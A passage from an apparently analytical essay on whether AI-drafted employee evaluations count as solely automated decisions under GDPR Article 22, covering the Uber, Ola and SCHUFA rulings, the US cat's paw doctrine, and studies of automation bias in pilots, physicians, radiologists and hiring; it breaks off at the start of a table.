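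The first element, a *decision*, excludes very little. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) counts any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. It is the Dutch regulator's advice to the government on automated checks of tax returns and benefit claims. An employer therefore can't avoid the article just by calling the text a draft. Bygrave similarly thought that the label "advice" would not be enough, but added that a decision must bind its maker to some degree, so that the maker is likely to act on it. By that test, a draft that managers routinely throw away would not be a decision.

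Whether a decision is *solely automated* depends on what people did between the machine's output and its effect on the worker. The regulators have tried to define this human involvement by setting conditions for a meaningful review.

The third element is an effect that is either legal or significant. A *legal effect* changes someone's rights or duties, as a dismissal does. Whether another effect is *significant* is harder to judge. The Dutch regulator would readily count an effect that lasts a long time, recurs or follows the person into another setting, but would not normally count the extra trouble of answering questions or going through a routine check. According to Bygrave, a decision that changes nothing can also be significant, for example if a psychometric test leads an employer to reject every applicant.

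| Document | What the decision is | When it would be solely automated | Whether the effect is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance review | The rating, or text that in practice settles the rating | Nobody assesses the worker's year before the review takes effect | Probably, if it determines a bonus or starts a performance improvement plan; probably not, if it is only feedback |
| Lateness warning | The choice to issue a warning | HR sends the letter without considering whether the lateness deserves one | Probably, because the warning stays on file and can support a later dismissal |
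| Promotion recommendation | The recommendation, if the committee nearly always follows it; otherwise the committee's vote | Neither the manager nor the committee considers whether the worker is ready | Probably, because the worker loses a higher salary, although the current job stays the same |

The effect does not have to be bad for the worker. The regulator concludes from the Dutch rulings on Uber and Ola that the test is whether this kind of decision can significantly affect people, regardless of its effect in a particular case. A flattering review that nobody checked could therefore breach Article 22. Bygrave had doubted that the old directive covered purely beneficial decisions.

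If a drafted evaluation meets all three elements, an EU employer needs an exception: the decision must be necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the worker's explicit consent. None of these exceptions fits easily. Managers wrote reviews for decades without language models, so it is hard to call the machine's decision necessary. Consent is doubtful when the worker has to worry about annoying the boss, and an opt-out like Citi's is not explicit consent. Under Article 22(4), an employer that fed the support engineer's medical leave into the tool would have to meet further conditions.

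### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

The most useful court cases concern drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, whose European operations are in the Netherlands. In 2020, drivers from the UK and Portugal went to court in Amsterdam after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. In early 2021, the district court reached opposite conclusions about Uber's deactivations in two cases.

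In the first ruling, the court declared the deactivations solely automated, annulled them and told Uber to restore the drivers' accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Slides on Zwenneblog (2022) date the ruling to 24 February. It was a default judgment because Uber had not appeared to defend itself. A Dutch court normally grants an undefended claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, so the judges never tested what Uber's staff had done. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of what the law counts as a solely automated decision.

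In the contested cases, on 11 March 2021, the same court accepted Uber's account that employees had investigated the suspected fraud, and found that Article 22 did not apply. However, it found that no human took part when Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings for trips classed as invalid, and it ordered Ola to explain the main criteria for those deductions.

The drivers appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process Uber defended. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. On paper, this process required more than many employers ask of a manager who signs a drafted review.

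The court found that Uber had not shown that the human checks were "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber had not explained how the staff influenced the decisions. The risk team worked in Kraków, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after the first alert before deciding whether to close the account.

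Uber won against the fourth driver. Nobody disputed that it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court thought the interview made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

So the three drivers won largely because Uber lacked proof. The court did not establish that the staff in Kraków had ignored the files, and some may have read them carefully. But under the GDPR's accountability principle, a company must be able to show that it complies, and protocols prove only what staff were supposed to do. An employer whose policy requires managers to "consider all relevant information" before signing is in much the same position as Uber.

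It is sensible for a court to look for an interview. A conversation with the support engineer would probably have brought up the moved deadlines, and a manager who then recommended against promotion would at least have heard the objection. But the test is fairly crude, since a manager can hold an interview after making up their mind.

The court also rejected the companies' claims that trade secrets allowed them not to explain how their fraud detection worked. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the judges found withholding this information disproportionate given the harm of unexplained dismissals. Uber was slow to comply with the order to provide information. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*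 (2023).

In Ola's appeal, the judges also considered a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The Dutch regulator interprets the ruling to mean that an automated profile can significantly affect drivers by changing how much work they get, especially if it does so repeatedly. This is relevant to reviews because a tool that reads last year's review when drafting this year's can repeat the same judgement every year.

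### The fine of August 2026

In August 2026 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. The case concerned Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. It began with a complaint that a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers.

According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud. The systems also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some temporarily and some permanently. The Dutch regulator treated these as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

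Uber denies part of this and has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The regulator calculated the fine as a share of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. The fine is roughly 1.85% of that, less than half the legal maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

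In the case that led to the large fine, the regulator found that no human had been involved at all, so it did not have to consider how much review is enough. A drafted evaluation nearly always has a reviewer, even if that is a manager who signs without reading. The 2023 appeal is therefore the better guide for employers, although it involved far less money and drew far less attention.

The fine does matter for the third element. The regulator counted temporary suspensions as significant because drivers lost income while suspended. An employer would therefore struggle to argue that a drafted evaluation had no significant effect merely because HR could correct it later. The support engineer would also lose income temporarily if they went without a bonus for three months during an appeal. Much could still change in court. PPC Land notes that nearly 40% of the total value of announced GDPR fines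 has been annulled or is under challenge.

### SCHUFA's score and the bank's decision

The parties in the Uber cases argued about what people did after the software had flagged a driver. A German case about credit scores raised the possibility that the machine's output is itself the decision, even though a person at another company makes the final choice.

SCHUFA is a credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay loans. A woman, called OQ in the judgment, was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). Suppliers of HR software make a very similar argument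 when they call a product "decision support".

The Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, sets out the reasoning. The Court first held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated score. It then found that SCHUFA's system carried out profiling automatically when it produced the score. Finally, it found that the score had a significant effect because a poor one led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Under the ruling, a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

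The Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and did not itself investigate how bank staff work. The ruling depended on how the bank's employees normally responded to a poor score, regardless of whether they could have approved the loan anyway.

The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of its score, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A company could then avoid Article 22 by separating the scoring from the decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court as linking this risk to circumstances "in which three stakeholders are involved" (the agency, the bank and the customer).

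### Drafts that stay inside one company

A drafted evaluation usually involves only the employer and the worker. The employer is responsible for both the tool and the manager, and it can look up which records the tool used. It could therefore argue that there is no gap in legal protection and that *SCHUFA* does not apply. The worker could reply that the Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many companies are involved, and that a manager who follows nearly every draft is doing what the bank's employees did.

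Dutch lawyers have had a similar argument about government departments that use their own risk scores. In March 2024 the state's legal adviser, the law firm Pels Rijcken, concluded that the tax authority was probably making a solely automated decision with a significant effect when it used profiles to choose people's tax returns for extra checks. This alarmed ministers, because no Dutch law specifically authorised such profiling in any sector.

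The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens disagreed in its advice that October. It thought public bodies could use such scores without a special law if they met five conditions. They had to check for discrimination beforehand, test for it periodically, and tell people about the profiling. A score could not automatically have other significant effects, for example because the system stored it or shared it for other purposes. Someone who understood how the system worked also had to intervene meaningfully before the selection had consequences. The cabinet accepted the advice in December 2024.

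Çapkurt thinks the regulator confused good practice with the legal test. Checking for discrimination is important, but it does not show whether a person or a machine decided. Çapkurt also objects to the emphasis on what the official knows about the algorithm, because Article 22 sets no standard for that knowledge. On this reading of *SCHUFA*, whether the machine decided depends on how the score affects the behaviour of the person who receives it.

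Çapkurt and the regulator would judge some managers' evaluations differently. One manager may have taken every training course on the drafting tool and still accept whatever it produces. Another may not know how the tool works but know the engineer well enough to write a different recommendation from memory. Çapkurt's test would treat only the first manager's evaluation as the machine's decision, while the regulator would object to both. Çapkurt has the better argument on the meaning of "solely", though the regulator's condition is sensible advice.

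Çapkurt applies the test to two systems that public bodies used internally. One was Slimme Check, an algorithm that Amsterdam tried out in 2023 on 1,582 applications for social assistance. It flagged 408 for investigation. Staff then used a six-question checklist to decide whether a colleague should investigate further. Çapkurt concludes that the algorithm's score probably did not determine what staff did, so the decision was probably not solely automated.

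The other system scored claims for childcare and rent benefits until 2020. The national benefits office gave high-scoring claims to a special team, whose members knew a claim was high-risk but not why. Some told investigators from the accounting firm PwC that they may have searched the documents extra carefully for evidence to confirm the score. Çapkurt cannot tell whether Article 22 applied, because nobody can now reconstruct how the scores affected individual claims.

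The benefits case closely resembles what can happen with drafted evaluations. A manager who reads "lacks ownership" in a draft and then searches the records for examples will probably find one, so the final text will contain real evidence that the manager found. The review would look thorough even if the manager never looked for examples of the engineer taking responsibility. In that case, the draft would have largely settled the outcome.

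*SCHUFA* probably adds little in the ordinary case of one employer, one manager and one draft. If the manager merely signs, the evaluation is already solely automated under the approach in the Uber appeal, and nobody needs to show that the draft itself was the decision. The ruling is more useful when one person passes the text to another. Suppose the manager signs the engineer's draft evaluation without reading it, and the promotion committee follows managers' recommendations in almost all cases. The committee is in much the same position as the bank's employees, and a worker could argue that the recommendation was the decision.

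The ruling could also matter if an outside company produces labels such as "pay attention" for many employers, using methods it keeps secret. An employer, like the bank, would then be unable to explain the label. But a software supplier that only processes data on an employer's instructions has a different legal role from SCHUFA, which calculated and sold scores on its own account. In that case, the employer would normally remain responsible and could not avoid explaining the result by pointing to the supplier.

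### The cat's paw doctrine in the United States

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but American courts have long dealt with employers who claim that an independent decision-maker corrected for a biased report. Courts call this the "cat's paw" problem: a biased supervisor influences the executive who signs the dismissal. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire for it.

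The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2011. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule about staying in his work area, but Staub said the rule did not exist. The other later reported that he had violated the warning by leaving without telling a supervisor, although Staub said he had left a voicemail. The hospital's vice-president of human resources read his personnel file and dismissed him. When Staub complained that the warning was fabricated, she did not ask the supervisor who had issued it.

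Nobody claimed that the vice-president herself was hostile to the military, and an appeals court found for the hospital because she had looked into the case and had not relied wholly on the supervisors. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intending to cause a dismissal or similar harm, and the act is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of that harm. A biased report can remain a cause even after a later investigation, if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it.

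This part of the ruling fits drafted evaluations well. Staub's personnel file contained a warning that nobody had properly checked, and the next accusation depended on it. The drafted lateness letter could do the same damage if an HR manager cites its invented "previous conversations" in a dismissal a year later. The test is also stricter than Article 22 in one respect. The support engineer's manager, who corrected the number of missed deadlines but left the recommendation alone, was probably involved enough to make the decision human under Article 22. Under *Staub*'s approach to causation, a court would still ask whether the recommendation was justified without the two false deadlines.

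The other part of the ruling is hard to apply to software. A language model has no hostility toward reservists and no intent to get anyone dismissed, so a court has no biased supervisor's intent to attribute to the employer. A worker could still use the doctrine if a hostile manager put slanted notes into the prompt, because the tool would be passing on a human's bias. The doctrine would be much harder to use if the model picked up the tone of a colleague's sarcastic messages. The colleague may not have intended to affect anyone's job, and the Supreme Court left open whether *Staub* covers co-workers at all. The doctrine does not help a worker if the model simply made up a fact.

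American workers can bring some discrimination claims without proving intent, by showing that a practice disadvantages a protected group. Such a disparate-impact claim could work against a tool that systematically marks down people who have taken long leave. It would not help the engineer whose evaluation contained a mistake about two deadlines, because an error about one person does not show a pattern affecting a group.

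### Changes to Article 22

The UK and the EU started with the same Article 22, but since 5 February 2026 the UK has allowed most solely automated decisions, subject to the four safeguards described earlier. If a tribunal found that a machine had decided the support engineer's review, a UK employer's main problem would be that it had not offered those safeguards. An EU employer would usually have had no right to leave the decision to the machine.

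The UK statute also gives some guidance on what makes human involvement meaningful, which the EU text leaves to regulators and judges. Under Article 22A, anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This should count against employers that rely heavily on drafts generated from company data. Ministers can also declare by regulation that certain kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful. That could give employers the clear minimum that the regulators' guidance lacks, but it could also let a government accept a very light review.

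The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records. If a UK employer made a solely automated decision based even partly on the engineer's medical leave, it would generally need the engineer's explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, instead of an individual right. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have differed under that text. The looser contract exception, which the Austrian Chamber of Labour opposes, might have changed that analysis, but the proposal would not make a symbolic review meaningful. Before considering the exceptions, a court would still have to decide whether the manager or the machine had evaluated the engineer.

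Governments have resisted the change too. The Council, which represents the member states, left it out of a compromise draft in February 2026. In August, PPC Land still described the Omnibus as a proposal. The 2016 wording continues to apply unless the Council and the European Parliament agree on a new text.

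## Whether reviewers catch errors in drafts

A manager can be involved enough for the law to treat an evaluation as a human decision and still sign a false statement. Experiments can measure how often that happens. Psychologists began running experiments of this kind in the 1990s, with pilots and cockpit computers.

### Cockpit experiments before language models

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and two colleagues tested whether people stop watching their instruments when a computer is monitoring them. They published the experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on the map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these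 events and told them what to do. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told these students that the gauges were always accurate but the aid could be wrong.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with a computer aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

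Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for students without it, even though the aid did harm when it failed. An employer could therefore be right that drafts improve its reviews on average, but a worker with a faulty draft could still be worse off than if the manager had written the review without one.

The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in the computer does not explain these results. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more mistakes of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it is a concern for employers who introduce a drafting tool by telling managers how much work it will take over from them.

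In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference. Neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction, or displaying "Verify" next to each one. Explaining automation bias to them reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all shut down an engine in response to a false computer warning of a fire, according to Aviation Today. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Managers who sincerely say they always check the records may likewise be wrong about what they do.

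Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and attributed much of what it found to limited attention. People with several things to do neglect the task that a machine seems to be handling. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not stop it. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though Skitka found that training can reduce one part of it.

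All of this work predates language models and involved alarms rather than written drafts. A manager may have days to respond, while the students had only seconds. But checking a draft may also take longer, since a manager may need twenty minutes to find out what happened to three deadlines, while a student could check a gauge at a glance. Managers seem likely to have the same attention problem as the students, since most write reviews on top of their ordinary work.

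### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

A much closer comparison comes from American hospitals, where language models draft replies to patients' messages and a clinician edits and sends them. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts in a simulation that they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts were faulty:

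- one misspelled the name of a medicine;
- one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports on 20 physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, four of which contained faults. At least 13 physicians missed each fault, and 15 missed the one involving a diabetic child. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

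In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts and missed two thirds of them on average, a detection rate of about 33%. A physician who is careful with one draft is probably careful with the next, so the 80 responses are not independent. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 44%. If each physician's four responses provided only as much information as a single response, the interval would be about 17% to 55%. The true rate for physicians like these could therefore be as low as one fault in six or as high as slightly more than half, but it is very unlikely to be close to 100%. Neither interval accounts for the choice of faults, and four other faults might have been easier or harder to catch.

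The figures also show that reviewers can edit a draft without catching its errors. At least 13 physicians missed each fault, but at most nine left the draft untouched, so at least four edited the draft and left the fault in. A manager could likewise soften "lacks ownership" in an evaluation but leave a faulty recommendation unchanged.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In their simulation 22% of the drafts were faulty, and a good tool may produce fewer faulty drafts. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) warns that as automation becomes more accurate, people become less able to notice its remaining failures. It also describes people who look at information that contradicts the computer but do not take it in.

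A falling detection rate would not necessarily harm workers. Suppose a better model reduces faulty drafts from 20 in every 100 to five, while the share of them that managers catch drops from a third to a fifth. The number of faulty drafts that get past managers would fall from about 13 to four. Workers would be better off, but only because the model improved.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many would have missed the diabetic child if they had written the reply themselves. But it shows that qualified people who are free to change every word often fail to correct a serious mistake. These physicians would have met most of the regulators' conditions on authority and competence.

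### Facts missing from clinical notes

Doctors also sign notes that AI "scribes" write after listening to a consultation. Like a model drafting an evaluation from company data, a scribe has to select what matters from a long record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. A companion audit of three commercial scribes by the same team found at least one verified failure in 31% of 565 notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

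These figures measure how often drafts are wrong before anyone corrects them. People leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact. That standard is stricter than good practice, since a short note can reasonably leave some facts out. Still, a manager who writes a review from memory will also omit things, so it would be unfair to blame the drafting tool for every gap.

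An employer could have a second model check the first one's drafts, but the second model may often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered a single fact in a clinical note, then asked a model to judge the faulty note and the correct one against the transcript. Across eight designs, the model scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact had been removed (chance would be 50%).

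The results improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each of them in the note. One version flagged 25% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another flagged 37% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the correct ones. Both needed a complete transcript. A similar tool could not flag the support engineer's medical leave, because the leave is not in the records it would search.

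People may not share this difficulty with noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. With only four faults to catch, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, but the result doesn't support the idea that human reviewers are especially bad at noticing what is missing.

### Clinicians who ignore or rewrite drafts

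Many clinicians don't use most of the drafts a model offers them. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. When a draft was available, they could start from it or from a blank reply, and on average they chose the draft 20% of the time. Use ranged from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among clinical pharmacists. The drafts saved no time, although clinicians who completed the surveys reported less mental load and exhaustion.

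NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that staff at NYU Langone Health started from the AI draft in 19.4% of cases in a study of more than 55,000 messages. Clinicians who used drafts usually changed them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all drafts in live pilots needed edits. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a trial in which physicians kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its substance.

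Reviewers who ignore four drafts in five are clearly not approving every draft, but the share of drafts they use doesn't measure how often they catch errors. A clinician may discard one draft because it is too long, then send the next with a wrong dose in it because it reads well.

Managers also have more reason to accept a draft than clinicians do. In one large sample, the clinicians' replies averaged 55 words, which a practised doctor can type in a minute or two. A performance review takes several paragraphs, and many managers put off writing it for weeks.

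The largest study on this side is *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026). They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, used most of them to train models, and based their main comparisons on 400 messages. Software compared each model's draft, sentence by sentence, with a clinician's reply. For 300 real patient messages, paid clinicians wrote the replies with enough time to do it properly. Only 7% of the drafts' content matched what those clinicians wrote, and the drafts covered only 26% of the clinicians' replies. These models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers and had not been adapted to the task, so stronger ones may do better.

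Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medicine might require her to adjust her diet. The physician replied by asking whether she could be pregnant. Timothy Burdick, a family doctor who co-wrote the study, guesses that drafting will help substantially only once physicians have to edit less than 30% of a draft's text.

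This is good evidence that drafts differ from what clinicians would write, but much weaker evidence that clinicians will correct them. Seegmiller and colleagues predicted the editing by assuming that clinicians would change each draft until it matched their own reply, and did not observe anyone editing. In Biro's study, physicians reviewed plausible drafts, and many left the errors uncorrected. A physician who might well think of pregnancy when writing from scratch might still approve a sensible-looking paragraph about diet.

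### Experts doing their own work

Many experiments on automation bias use students or paid online workers, who have little reason to care about the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, think this explains much of the effect. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts a task suited to their work, and three others that did so found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest.

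If Ziadeh and Knoche are right, managers should do better than Skitka's students, because managers know the job and have to live with the consequences of the review. But Ziadeh and Knoche counted studies without pooling effect sizes, and a small study can easily fail to detect a real bias. Biro's physicians were also experts doing a familiar task, and they missed most of the faults.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an even clearer warning, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

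| Experience of the radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when given a wrong suggestion. A supporter of Ziadeh and Knoche could answer that no patient's treatment depended on the result, so these experts had less at stake than they would at work. The same is true of Biro's simulation. Settling the point would require measuring how often reviewers catch errors during real work, where researchers cannot let a dangerous message reach a patient.

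Expertise can also mean general experience or knowledge of the particular case. A radiologist knows a lot about mammograms but has never seen this one before. The support engineer's manager may know less about evaluating people than a radiologist knows about scans, but has watched this engineer all year. That knowledge probably helps the manager catch errors in the draft more than general experience would.

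### Which faults the engineer's manager would notice

The manager is most likely to catch the error about the three missed deadlines. A manager who took the client's calls will probably remember that two of the dates moved, and the draft's sentence is specific enough to remind them. A manager who did not deal with the client will probably check the project tracker, which still shows the original dates and will seem to confirm the error.

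No record can settle whether the engineer "lacks ownership", so the manager's existing opinion will matter more. A manager who thinks highly of the engineer will probably object to the phrase. A manager who vaguely feels that the engineer could do more may accept it without asking for an example, and reading the phrase may have strengthened that feeling. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that people tend to rely on AI more when predicting the future than when establishing facts about the present. The recommendation against promotion is a prediction, so the manager may examine it less critically than the count of deadlines.

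The engineer's medical leave is probably the hardest of the three to catch, mainly because it appears nowhere on the manager's screen and the manager has to remember it. In Biro's diabetes case, by contrast, the child's symptoms were in the message the physician was answering, and 15 of 20 physicians still sent a reply that ignored them. Biro's physicians did about equally badly on omissions and false statements, and Skitka's students made more commission errors than omission errors, so the experiments do not show that people generally find omissions harder to catch.

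That memory gives the manager an advantage over a physician answering a patient they have met twice. The manager approved the leave, or at least had to find someone to cover the work, so it may be one of the first things they remember if they stop to recall the engineer's year. But a manager who joined the team in November won't have that memory, and one who checks twelve drafts in an afternoon, sentence by sentence, may never stop to recall the year.

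Medicine also has clearer right answers. Any doctor would agree that a child with ketoacidosis needs urgent care, so researchers can count the replies that left this out. Two good managers could disagree about whether the engineer lacks ownership without either making an error that an experimenter could score. A detection rate for drafted evaluations would therefore cover false facts, important omissions and unsupported claims, but would leave out many of the judgements that matter most to the worker.

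None of the experiments described here tested managers on drafted evaluations, so applying a figure from medicine to them is guesswork. If managers caught faults at the same rate as Biro's physicians, a manager with twelve drafts that each contained one fault would sign eight of them uncorrected. Managers who know their teams well could do much better, and those who rarely see the people they supervise could do worse. An employer could measure how often its own managers catch faults by planting errors in drafts.

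Managers are also unlikely to learn from the faults they miss. If a doctor overlooks ketoacidosis, the child gets sicker and the doctor will probably hear about it within days. But if the committee turns the engineer down because of two deadlines the client moved, the engineer stays in the same job and nobody sees how the promotion would have gone. Unless the engineer complains, the manager will still believe this year's drafts were accurate when reviewing next year's.

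## Whether a draft changes the reviewer's own judgement

A manager can correct every false statement in a draft and still reach a verdict they would not have reached alone. The support engineer's manager may fix the deadlines and remember the medical leave, but they have still read several paragraphs of argument against promotion. Comparing the signed text with the records will not reveal this influence, because the text may contain nothing false. To detect it, researchers have to compare the verdicts of people who saw the machine's assessment with those of people who did not. Two of the larger experiments of this kind concern hiring, and their results at first appear to conflict.

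### Shortlists of equally qualified applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist job applicants. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any shortlist that included this person. Every remaining shortlist therefore had two people from one group and one from the other.

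Participants made their first shortlist without help and the other three after seeing simulated recommendations. One set of recommendations favoured neither group. Another was moderately biased, using rates based on how real language models had ranked similar résumés, or the same rates swapped between the groups. The most extreme set recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

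Without recommendations, participants chose a white majority for well-paid jobs about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the system recommended only the white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white applicants. When the system's bias was moderate, the figures were 75% and 25%, almost exactly the rates at which it had favoured white applicants.

People who thought poorly of the system's advice could still be swayed by it. When the system recommended only non-white applicants for well-paid jobs, participants who rated its advice as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a white majority than without the advice. Among participants who called the advice unimportant, choices barely changed when it matched the stereotype of white people in high-status jobs, but shifted by 49 points on average when it contradicted the stereotype.

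Some participants took an implicit association test before the shortlisting and others took it afterwards. The test, which some employers use in bias training, measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high status. Those who took it first made choices that were about 13% less stereotypical. However, none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, and participants' test scores did not predict their choices. The result justifies another trial, but employers should not rely on it yet.

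### Professionals who overrode nearly half the advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a larger experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already completed timed addition problems and decided how much of a loan to repay. The HR professionals earned more if a person they hired had solved more problems, and the bankers earned what a borrower they picked had repaid.

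About a third of the professionals worked alone. The others saw grades from one of two statistical models, neither of them a language model. The "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" model ignored both. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

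The professionals followed the two models equally often, but only slightly more often than chance. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, though the equal rates alone might have suggested automation bias.

Official summaries of the study give different impressions. According to EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were "just as likely to follow" advice whether or not the system was fair. Both descriptions fit the data, but someone who read only the second could easily think the professionals usually followed the advice.

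In the full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) also calculated what participants lost by not following the advice. In the table, scores for the bankers are points repaid on a loan of 100, and scores for HR are sums solved.

| Professionals | Average score of the applicants they chose | Average score of the applicants the model recommended |
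|---|---|---|
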